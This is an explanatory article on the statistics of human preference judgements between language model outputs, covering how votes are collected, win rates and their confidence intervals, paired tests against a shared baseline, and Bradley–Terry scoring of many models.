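# Statistical analysis of human preference judgements between language model outputs

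## What does a preference judgement record, and what is a win rate?

A preference judgement is one person's verdict on two responses to the same prompt. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these judgements in large numbers because many requests, such as writing a cover letter or explaining a mortgage, have no single correct answer. They use the judgements to estimate how often people prefer one model's responses to another's, and rank the models on that basis. The statistical methods are much older than language models. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a law of comparative judgement in 1927, and the best-known public ranking of language models still uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

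Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over marks out of ten for their public voting site because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading standard. Comparisons are also quick. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to make a comparison and 4.73 minutes to score by rubric, a list of criteria with points attached.

### One judgement, step by step

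*Command A* (2025) describes a fairly typical evaluation, which Cohere ran for its language model of the same name. Annotators wrote a collection of prompts, which Cohere cut to about 800. For each judgement, an annotator sees one prompt and two responses, one from Command A and one from a competitor, in random order. The annotator rates each response from 1 to 5, can label common faults, and then states a preference on a five-option scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other.

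The shuffle matters because people do not treat the two sides of a screen alike. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) reports a bias towards the left-hand response in one stream of votes from 2026. Random order does not remove this bias, but it means that both language models benefit from it equally on average.

The resulting verdict applies only to the two texts compared, and a second request would probably have produced different texts, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. It also records one person's judgement on one day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their first answers, and picked the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% where they had answered "slightly better". Ten people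 are too few to estimate those rates precisely, but the same person can clearly judge the same two texts differently on another day.

### Answer formats

| Format | Options | What a verdict can record |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A, B | direction only |
| Tie allowed | A, tie, B | direction, or no preference |
| Tie and rejection | A, B, tie, both are bad | also whether either response was acceptable |
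| Graded scale | A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B much better | direction and strength |

Designers also mix these. NVIDIA offers five graded options, a button that marks both outputs as bad, and another that skips the match.

Annotators often choose no winner when the format allows it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The share of ties depends heavily on the question. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual collection of human preferences, ties make up 94.6% of judgements about safety and 13.8% of judgements about overall quality. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) found a similar gap, with 65% ties on trust, ethics and safety and 10% on the overall winner,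 presumably because annotators have little reason to prefer one harmless response to another.

"Both are bad" is the only answer that judges the responses against the voter's own standard instead of against each other. That standard can change over time. Chen and colleagues tracked pairs of language models whose versions stayed the same, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month between January and August 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Changes in the prompts, the interface and the way companies served the models did not explain the rise, and they attribute it to voters becoming harder to please.

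Analysts must then convert the votes into numbers, and their methods differ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a "both are bad" vote as 0, so the last two can't be distinguished from the codes alone. Cohere's annotators had no "both are bad" button. Cohere counted a tie as half a win and ignored the difference between "slightly" and "much", though alternatives to both conventions exist.

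### Panels and platforms

The judgements come from two kinds of study. In one, researchers recruit a panel of annotators to judge a fixed set of pairs of answers. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used twenty prompts, each answered by six language models. For each prompt, it used six of the fifteen possible pairs, chosen so that each answer appeared in exactly two. Six annotators judged all 120 pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. Because every annotator judged the same pairs, the researchers could measure agreement between them. They excluded one annotator who agreed with the others less than the others agreed with each other. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between one annotator who called a tie and another who chose a winner, and the rest were over which answer was better.

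On a public platform, the pairs are not fixed in advance. A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads two anonymous responses and votes, then sees the names of the language models. Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like, but the site counts only votes cast before the names appear. The voters are unpaid, and LMArena (an earlier name for the site) told them they were under no pressure to vote when unsure, so some close comparisons probably never reach the data. After each vote the site draws two new language models, and the voter can continue the conversation with the earlier text as context. LMArena (2025) found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session; one session had 118 votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site can show new and leading language models more often than others, and it reweights the votes to compensate.

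Cohere preferred its own panel because a new model on Chatbot Arena may need several thousand votes before its score is reliable, and because visitors' prompts tend to be about simple topics. But a panel tests models only on the prompts that somebody thought to write. Petrova and colleagues combined features of both designs by paying 23,404 people, recruited to fill quotas by age, ethnicity and politics in the US and UK, and letting them choose their own topics.

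Either way the data end up in a table with one row per judgement. Here is an invented one, with three language models (A, B, C), four prompts and three annotators:

| Row | Prompt | Annotator | Left | Right | Verdict | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | J1 | A | B | left much better | A |
| 2 | P1 | J2 | B | A | left slightly better | B |
| 3 | P2 | J1 | B | A | right slightly better | A |
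| 4 | P2 | J3 | A | B | tie | none |
| 5 | P3 | J2 | A | C | left slightly better | A |
| 6 | P3 | J3 | C | A | right much better | A |
| 7 | P4 | J1 | C | B | right slightly better | B |
| 8 | P4 | J2 | B | C | right slightly better | C |

Rows 1 and 2 concern the same two texts, and J1 supplied three of the eight rows, so the rows are not eight independent pieces of evidence. On a platform, the same prompt would hardly ever appear twice. The table that LMArena released in 2025 has fields for the two language models, the verdict, the session and the vote's position in the session. The log that Chen and colleagues used also includes a scrambled voter identifier, which the site derives from the voter's network address.

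### The win rate

In the table, A meets B four times and wins two, loses one and ties one. With a tie as half a win, that is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. This number describes four rows. What people want to know is the win rate behind it, the figure they would get if they could collect judgements without end. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, define it as an average over prompts and over the responses that the two language models might give. With the annotators written in as well, the definition is

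$$W(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,j,\,a,\,b}\,[\,z\,]$$

where x is a prompt drawn from some population of prompts, j is a person drawn from some population of annotators, a and b are responses that A and B generate for x, and z is 1 if j prefers a, 0 if j prefers b, and 0.5 for a tie. The symbol E means the average over all of these draws. The observed 62.5% is an estimate of W.

W changes when any of the populations changes, even if the language models stay the same. For example, it depends on the mix of prompts. Command A's win rate against GPT-4.5 Preview was 47.2% on general prompts, 38.3% on code and 30.7% on reasoning. Cohere's collection has 350, 300 and 150 prompts of these kinds, which gives an overall win rate of about 41%. Equal numbers of each kind would give about 39%, and general prompts alone 47%. Each of these is the win rate for a different mix of prompts, and none is the true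 one. The right mix depends on what the reader wants to use the language model for.

The choice of annotators matters as much. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of votes, with instructions to check facts carefully. Site visitors had given GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81.2% over Llama-2-13B, but they had missed some factual errors, and the two students gave it 89.4% and 86.9% on the same responses. Annotators can also differ for reasons unrelated to care. Petrova and colleagues found that the language model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the order of some pairs of language models on Arena reverses with the language of the prompt. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, who are not representative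 of the general public.

The responses also form a population. A and B each stand for a language model with particular settings. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation) or a tighter length limit can change what the model writes, even though its name stays the same.

Averaging also hides how preferences vary between prompts. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives each prompt its own probability that a person will prefer model A's output. A 60% win rate for A could mean that this probability is 0.6 on every prompt, or that everyone prefers A on six prompts in ten and B on the other four. In the second case, a user would benefit from keeping both models.

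### Why 60% depends on the opponent

On the same general prompts, Command A had a win rate of 50.4% against GPT-4o and 68.8% against Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Suppose a rival company announces a 60% win rate for its model against Llama 3.3. If the prompts and annotators were comparable, this is a weaker result than Command A's 68.8% against the same opponent, even though 60% is higher than the 50.4% against GPT-4o.

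A win rate pooled over several opponents still depends on which opponents the language model faced. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) points out that a raw win rate counts a win over a weak opponent the same as a win over a strong one, so a model can gain several points by facing weaker opponents. Comparing every model with the same opponent is better, but the choice of opponent still matters. If the models nearly always beat it, their win rates will all be close to 100%. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which used automated judges rather than people, found that a poor choice of common opponent can waste a substantial part of the evaluation budget.

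A full comparison of language models would give a win rate for every pair, and Chiang and colleagues call this set of win rates the win matrix. Fifty language models make 1,225 pairs, and many would have few votes or none. To fill the gaps, a statistical model has to give each language model a score and turn the difference between two scores into a win rate. Percentages are a poor scale for these scores, because a language model that already wins 90% of the time cannot gain another 20 percentage points.

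The usual scale for analysing win rates is log-odds. If p is the win rate, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.

| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

The logistic function runs the other way, from log-odds x back to a win rate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

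Whatever x is, p stays between 0 and 1. An advantage of 0.41 raises a 50% win rate to 60%, but a 90% win rate only to about 93%.

### Standard error and confidence interval

Suppose the true win rate, W, is 60% and two teams each collect 100 independent judgements, with no ties. One team might count 57 wins and the other 64. The standard error measures how far an observed win rate typically falls from W. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. Collecting four times as many judgements would halve it.

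The simplest 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a team that observes 60 wins in 100, this gives 50.4% to 69.6%. The 95% means that if many teams repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain W. With 240 wins in 400, the interval is narrower, from 55.2% to 64.8%. If the 100 judgements came from only five people, the formula would usually make the interval too narrow.

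The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for sampling from the wrong population. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate over Llama-2-13B was 81.2% among Chatbot Arena's visitors. Ten times as many votes from those visitors would have given a more precise estimate of their preferences, but would not have shown what the win rate is among people who check the facts.

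## How is a confidence interval for one win rate computed?

The usual 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is the estimated win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well enough for a few hundred judgements on two closely matched language models. It can be very inaccurate with only twenty judgements, or when one model wins nearly every time, and other formulas do better in those cases with little extra work. All of these formulas assume that there are no ties and that the judgements are independent. Ties change the variance, and repeated annotators or prompts break independence, so neither problem can be fixed by switching to a better formula of this kind.

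### Deriving the Wald interval

Code each judgement z as 1 if language model A wins and 0 if B wins. The mean of z is W, the true win rate. Its variance is the average squared distance from W. That distance is 1−W with probability W, and W with probability 1−W, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = W(1-W)^2 + (1-W)W^2 = W(1-W)$$

The observed win rate, p̂, is the average of n such judgements. The variances of independent judgements add, so the number of wins has variance nW(1−W). Dividing the number of wins by n divides its variance by n², so p̂ has variance W(1−W)/n. The standard error of p̂ is the square root of this variance.

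The central limit theorem supplies the 1.96. It implies that the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal curve, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. So in about 95% of studies,

$$|\hat p - W| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows W, which appears on both sides. The Wald interval gets round this by putting p̂ in place of W under the square root:

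$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

That substitution causes the most obvious failures. If A wins 20 judgements out of 20, p̂(1−p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty after only 20 judgements. If A wins 19 out of 20, the upper limit is 104.6%.

### Three alternatives

E. B. Wilson's interval, from 1927, leaves W where it is. Squaring both sides of the inequality gives a quadratic in W, and its two roots are the limits. With w wins, l losses and c = 1.96, they are

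$$\frac{w + c^2/2 \;\pm\; c\sqrt{wl/n + c^2/4}}{n + c^2}$$

Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the centre is now a weighted average of p̂ and one half, as though the analyst had added about four judgements and split them evenly between the two sides. The one half gets 16% of the weight with 20 real judgements and less than 2% with 200.

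The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact binomial probability of each possible number of wins instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the win rate at which the chance of getting at least the observed number of wins would be 2.5%. Its upper limit is the win rate at which the chance of getting at most that many wins would be 2.5%.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution, which describes which win rates are plausible before anyone has seen data. The Jeffreys prior is the Beta(½, ½) distribution, which is symmetrical about 50% and fairly flat in the middle. After w wins and l losses, the updated distribution is Beta(w+½, l+½), and the interval runs from its 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th. If A has won every judgement, the upper limit is set to 100% instead.

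| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 wins of 200 | 53.2% to 66.8% | 53.1% to 66.5% | 52.9% to 66.8% | 53.1% to 66.6% |
| 14 wins of 20 | 49.9% to 90.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% | 45.7% to 88.1% | 48.3% to 86.4% |
| 20 wins of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 88.3% to 100% |

With 120 wins of 200, the choice of formula would not change anyone's decision. With 14 of 20, the limits differ by several percentage points between formulas, but every interval is so wide that the size of A's advantage remains very uncertain. The Wald interval is useless only with 20 of 20, where its width is zero.

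### What each interval guarantees

Coverage is the share of repeated studies whose interval contains W. The Wald interval's coverage approaches 95% only as the sample grows, and does so erratically. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its exact coverage when W is 50%, which should be the easy case. Coverage is 95.1% with 17 judgements, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40.

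Coverage drops between 17 and 18 judgements because wins come in whole numbers. With 17 judgements, the interval misses 50% if either language model wins 13 or more, which has a 4.9% chance. With 18, it still misses if either model wins 13 or more, but the chance of that rises to 9.6%. Even with 40 judgements at a win rate of 50%, the Wald interval's coverage is only 91.9%. The expected 20 wins and 20 losses easily meet a common textbook condition for using the interval safely, which is at least 5 or 10 of each.

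The coverage of Wilson's interval also fluctuates, but around 95%, while the Wald interval's coverage is mostly below that. Brown and colleagues found win rates very close to 0% or 100% where Wilson's coverage falls to about 84%. Away from those extremes, it varies much less than Wald's. In large samples where the rarer result is expected at least five times, the lowest coverage is 93.6% for Wilson and 87.0% for Wald.

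Clopper–Pearson is the only one of the four methods that guarantees at least 95% coverage for every win rate and sample size. This makes its intervals wider, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the analyst needs the guarantee.

Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true win rate lies in the Jeffreys interval. A confidence interval does not give such a probability for a particular study. The Jeffreys interval's coverage in repeated studies, averaged over all win rates, is also very close to 95%. It does poorly when one side wins every comparison. A language model with a true win rate of 88% would win 20 out of 20 about 8% of the time, but the Jeffreys interval for that result starts at 88.3% and so misses the true rate. Brown and colleagues suggest using the Clopper–Pearson lower limit in this case, which is 83.2%.

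Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 judgements. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simple: it applies the Wald formula after adding two wins and two losses to the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends Wilson for win rates in general. This seems a sensible default, since the formula takes one line of code and has no disadvantage in large samples.

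### Testing whether the win rate is 50%

Sometimes the question is only whether people prefer A to B at all. If W were exactly 50%, A's wins would behave like heads in n tosses of a fair coin, so the analyst can add up the exact probabilities of results at least as extreme as the observed one. This is the exact binomial test, also called the sign test because it uses only the direction of each comparison.

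A fair coin has a 5.8% chance of landing heads 14 or more times in 20 flips. Six or fewer heads would be equally lopsided, so the two-sided p-value for 14 wins of 20 is 0.115. The p-value is 0.041 for 15 wins of 20, about 0.006 for 120 of 200, and about two in a million for 20 of 20.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two language models were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. Winning 14 of 20 comparisons doesn't show that the models are equally good either, since the Wilson interval for that result goes up to 85.5%.

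Each interval has a matching test. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains 50% whenever the exact p-value is above 0.05. The Wilson interval matches a normal-approximation test that uses the standard error at W = 50%, so it can disagree with the exact test in close cases. For 60 wins of 100, the Wilson interval is 50.2% to 69.1%, which excludes 50%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is 49.7% to 69.7%, which includes it, and the exact p-value is 0.057. The evidence is borderline, and an analyst who picks the method after seeing the result can choose whether the interval excludes 50%.

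The Wald interval can exclude 50% even when the difference between two language models is not significant at the 5% level in an exact binomial test. If A wins 26 of 40 comparisons, the 95% Wald interval runs from 50.2% to 79.8%, which narrowly excludes 50%, but two equal models would produce a result at least that lopsided 8.1% of the time.

### Why resampling does not repair a small sample

The bootstrap is a popular way to avoid choosing a formula. The analyst draws n judgements with replacement from the n in the data, computes the win rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap seems to need fewer assumptions than a formula does.

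For single win/loss judgements, the bootstrap gives almost the same interval as the Wald method. If the data contain 14 wins of 20, each draw has a 70% chance of being a win, so the number of wins in a resample follows a binomial distribution with a win rate of 70%. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 50% to 90%, against 49.9% to 90.1% for Wald. If the data contain 20 wins of 20, every resample also contains 20 wins, and the interval has zero width. Drawing ten thousand resamples reduces random error in the calculation but doesn't add data from new prompts or annotators.

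Anglin compared the methods in simulations with 10 to 250 observations and true proportions from 50% to 95%. The simulations were about the accuracy of text classifiers, but the same mathematics applies to wins and losses as to correct and incorrect labels. The Wald interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling improved the bootstrap, for much the same reason that Wilson's shift towards one half helps. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

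The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that have no simple formula for their standard error. One win rate is not such a quantity.

### How much does the choice matter in practice?

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem (CLT), which gives the Wald interval for wins and losses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". Both papers are mainly about benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, but their formulas apply equally to independent win/loss judgements.

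Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations), 80,000 in total. They then computed several kinds of interval for each dataset and counted how often each kind contained the true rate. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds, and the results barely changed.

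At 100 observations, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with smaller datasets, and the bootstrap also did worse, even with 10,000 resamples. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior stayed close to their stated coverage at all four dataset sizes. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

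The 92.5% is an average over all possible success rates, which makes the Wald interval look worse than it would in a typical contest between language models. When every true rate is equally likely, every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely too. Half of the datasets with three observations will therefore be all successes or all failures, and the Wald interval for those has zero width. Even with 100 observations, about 2% of datasets are like this, which accounts for roughly 2 of the 7.5 percentage points by which coverage falls short of 100%. Two language models of similar quality would almost never produce 100 wins in a row. If W is 50%, the exact coverage with 100 judgements is 94.3%.

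But many comparisons are lopsided. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate over Llama-2-13B, for instance, was above 80%. Brown and colleagues show that the Wald interval's coverage is unpredictable when the true rate is even closer to 0% or 100%. With 100 observations, coverage is 95.2% for a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% for a true rate of 10.7%. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with the true rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, and with rates concentrated around 50%. The results were broadly similar, except that their Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples when the true rates clustered around 50%, because a flat prior gives too much weight to extreme rates.

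Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than the papers' titles suggest. Miller's advice is for evaluations with many questions, and Miller suggests that new ones have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the central limit theorem works with thousands of observations, and they deliberately avoid naming a cut-off. The two papers differ on whether to keep using it by default. Bowyer and colleagues have the better case for a single win rate, since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and doesn't require an analyst to decide whether the sample is large enough. Even a large evaluation can leave small samples when the results are broken down by category. For example, only 150 of Cohere's roughly 800 prompts tested reasoning.

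### Two language models against the same baseline

Evaluators often compare two new language models, A and B, with the same older model, C, instead of with each other. They then want to know the difference between A's and B's win rates against C.

Suppose that A and B each face C on the same 200 prompts, with one judgement per comparison. A wins 120 times (60%) and B wins 104 times (52%). The Wilson intervals are 53.1% to 66.5% for A and 45.1% to 58.8% for B. They overlap, and many readers would conclude that the data can't separate A from B. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the intervals ignore which prompts each one won. Here is the full breakdown:

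| | B beats C | B loses to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| A loses to C | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

A and B tend to win on the same prompts. This is what one would expect if C answers some prompts badly, since almost any competitor would beat it there. The variance of the difference has to take account of this:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \frac{W_A(1-W_A) + W_B(1-W_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_A, z_B)}{n}$$

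W_A and W_B are the win rates of A and B against C, and z_A and z_B are their results on the same prompt. The covariance is the share of prompts on which both A and B beat C, minus the share expected if their results were independent. Here it is 0.42 − 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.108.

Without the covariance, the standard error of the 8-point difference is √((0.24 + 0.2496)/200), or 4.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 17.7 points. Including the covariance reduces the standard error to √((0.24 + 0.2496 − 0.216)/200), or 3.7 points, and the interval from the same judgements then runs from 0.8 to 15.2 points, which excludes zero. An evaluator who used separate prompts for A and B would need about 358 prompts for each to get the same precision.

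The sign test also has a version for this design, called McNemar's test. The 84 prompts on which both won and the 60 on which both lost don't help separate A from B, so the test uses only the other 56. A won 36 of those and B won 20, which gives an exact p-value of 0.044. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact version of the test when the two models' results differ on fewer than 25 prompts and an approximation otherwise.

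The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation between the two sets of results. If both have the same variance, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. Miller works through an example with that correlation but mistakenly puts the reduction at one third. The two variances are 1/12 each and the covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference falls from 1/6 to 1/12, not to the 1/9 that Miller gives.

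The paired interval is still a normal approximation, so it can be unreliable in small samples. In simulations of paired results, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian interval they tried had too little coverage when there were few observations. They recommend a Bayesian method that estimates the correlation along with the two success rates. Arawjo found that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 observations, so it is best kept for small studies. With 200 prompts, 56 of which gave different results for the two models, the ordinary paired interval should be adequate.

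Covariance can also be negative, in which case ignoring it makes the interval too narrow. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) asked 107 people to choose among answers from four versions of a language model, each trained by a different method. The new method won 39.1% of the choices on one dataset, with a Wald interval of 29.9% to 48.3%. The paper cites such intervals as proof that its win rates are statistically distinct from those of the other methods, but an interval for one win rate cannot show that. Choosing one answer means rejecting the other three, so a high count for one method tends to mean low counts for the rest. For example, if the runner-up had won 28%, the margin of error on the 11-point gap would be 12.6 points without the covariance and 15.4 points with it.

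Readers can't calculate any of this from two win rates and their standard errors alone. They also need the correlation, so Miller asks evaluators to publish it with the difference and its paired standard error.

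## How does the Bradley–Terry model score many language models at once?

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model one score and assumes that the log-odds of A beating B equal A's score minus B's. If A's score is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, the log-odds are 0.4, and A should win about 60% of the time. Software finds the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, using every pair at once. Analysts can therefore compare two language models that were never judged against each other by using their results against shared opponents. This works only to the extent that one score per language model can account for all the win rates, and sometimes it can't account for those in real votes.

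### From hidden quality to a win rate

Suppose an annotator forms an impression of how good each response is and prefers the one that seems better. The impression of A's response is β_A + ε_A. Here β_A is A's score, which is the same in every judgement, and ε_A is noise, such as an unusually good response or a distracted annotator. A wins when β_A + ε_A is greater than β_B + ε_B, which happens when ε_B − ε_A is less than β_A − β_B. So

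$$W(A,B) = F(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

where F(x) is the probability that the difference between the two noise terms is less than x.

Thurstone's 1927 version assumes that the noise follows a normal curve. Thurstone applied it to judgements of weights and handwriting, and later to attitudes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. F is then the logistic function:

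$$W(A,B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}} = \frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A}+e^{\beta_B}}$$

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a psychological argument for each version. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its noise is roughly normal. If it is the strongest of those stimuli, its noise usually follows a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is logistic.

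The choice between normal and logistic noise rarely matters in practice. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, normal noise implies that A beats C 69.4% of the time, and logistic noise implies 69.2%. The difference is larger at the extremes. If both win rates are 90%, normal noise implies that A beats C 99.5% of the time, and logistic noise implies 98.8%.

Another argument for the Bradley–Terry model requires no assumptions about psychology. In 1955, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that odds should multiply, so that A's odds of beating C are its odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C. If each language model has one score, this rule leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Ernst Zermelo first published the formula in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

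### Fitting the scores

The likelihood is the probability of getting exactly the recorded winners, given a set of scores. If the judgements are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$L(\beta) = \prod_{i \ne j} \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}\right)^{w_{ij}}$$

where w_ij is the number of times that i beat j. Software maximises the logarithm of L, which has no false peaks for an optimiser to get stuck on. At the maximum, each language model's expected number of wins, given the opponents it faced, equals the number it actually won.

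This is an ordinary logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of an outcome are a weighted sum of the columns in a table. Here each language model has a column, which holds +1 when its response was on the left, −1 when it was on the right, and 0 when it did not take part. These are the seven decisive judgements from the invented table in the first section:

| Row | A | B | C | Left response won |
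|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The regression weights are the scores. For row 1, the weighted sum is β_A − β_B, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The regression has no intercept, because an intercept would represent an advantage for the left-hand side.

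If C's score is set to 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.77 for A and 0.60 for B. They imply that A beats B 76.4% of the time and C 85.5% of the time. A met B three times and C twice, so its expected number of wins is 3 × 0.764 + 2 × 0.855 = 4.0, which matches the table. B and C each won one of their two meetings, but the scores give B a 65% win rate over C because B also won one of its three meetings with A, while C lost both of its meetings with A. Seven judgements are far too few to trust any of these figures, but indirect evidence of this kind also affects scores on large leaderboards.

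Some software fits a log-linear version, which models counts instead of individual judgements. *The prefmod Package* (Dittrich and Hatzinger, 2011) uses an example in which people compared six cities. In one group, 91 people preferred London to Paris, 51 preferred Paris, and 10 were undecided. The model adds London's score minus Paris's to the logarithm of the first count, subtracts it from the logarithm of the second, and leaves it out of the third. The log-odds of preferring London are therefore twice the difference between the scores. For these two cities alone, the log-odds are ln(91/51) = 0.58, so the log-linear scores would differ by 0.29. Readers who compare scores from different packages need to check which version each one uses.

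*Squibs: Evaluating Human Pairwise Preference Judgments* (Dras, 2015) made an early case for using log-linear Bradley–Terry models to evaluate language technology. Machine translation researchers were already ranking systems by human comparisons, but mostly with other methods. *IRT-based Aggregation Model of Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons for Evaluating Machine Translations* (Otani, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2016) describes several of these methods from an annual translation contest. The official 2013 rankings used the frequency of wins. Other researchers proposed using a statistical model with normally distributed quality, or TrueSkill, a rating system designed for online games. The log-linear version is attractive partly because it can include more than wins and losses. For example, Dittrich and Hatzinger's table includes undecided answers and the respondents' sex.

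### Which scores can the data determine?

The Bradley–Terry model predicts win rates from the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predictions. The data can therefore determine only the differences. Analysts have to choose a zero point, usually by setting one language model's score to 0 or making the scores average 0. A score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and a language model's published score can change because analysts chose a different zero point.

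Sometimes the data can't determine the differences either. If A beats B 20 times out of 20, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite estimate of the gap exists. The same happens when one group of language models wins every comparison with another group, even if results within each group are mixed.

The votes determine finite gaps between scores only if, however the analyst divides the language models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If no comparisons link the two groups, every gap between them fits equally well. A single linking vote is not enough, because the group that won it has never lost to the other, so the fit keeps improving as the gap widens.

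Software may still output scores in these cases, either because the optimiser stopped early or because the program penalises large scores by default. The gap between the two groups' scores then depends on the stopping rule or the penalty. A deliberate penalty can be reasonable, but the analyst should report it. The alternative is to collect more comparisons between the two groups.

Comparing every system with the same baseline also links them all. Otani and colleagues used their own statistical model to test how the choice of baseline affects scores estimated from human judgements of Spanish–English translation. The scores were most accurate with a baseline that won 34.8% of its comparisons, lost 34.5% and tied the rest. A baseline that lost 69.4% gave inaccurate scores.

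### What if the third win rate does not fit?

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 judgements, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C have never been compared. Each win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these add up to 0.811 for A against C, which implies that A beats C 69% of the time. The 95% interval for this prediction runs from 56% to 80%. It is wider than the Wilson interval for 69 wins in 100 direct judgements, which is 59% to 77%, because it combines the sampling error of two win rates.

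Now suppose somebody collects those 100 judgements and A wins only 55. No set of scores can reproduce win rates of 60%, 60% and 55%. The best-fitting scores imply 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C, each about five percentage points from the observed rate.

This could still be due to chance. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed wins with those the scores predict, gives a p-value of 0.08. With 1,000 judgements per pair and the same percentages, the p-value would be less than one in a million, and the Bradley–Terry model would clearly fail to fit these three language models.

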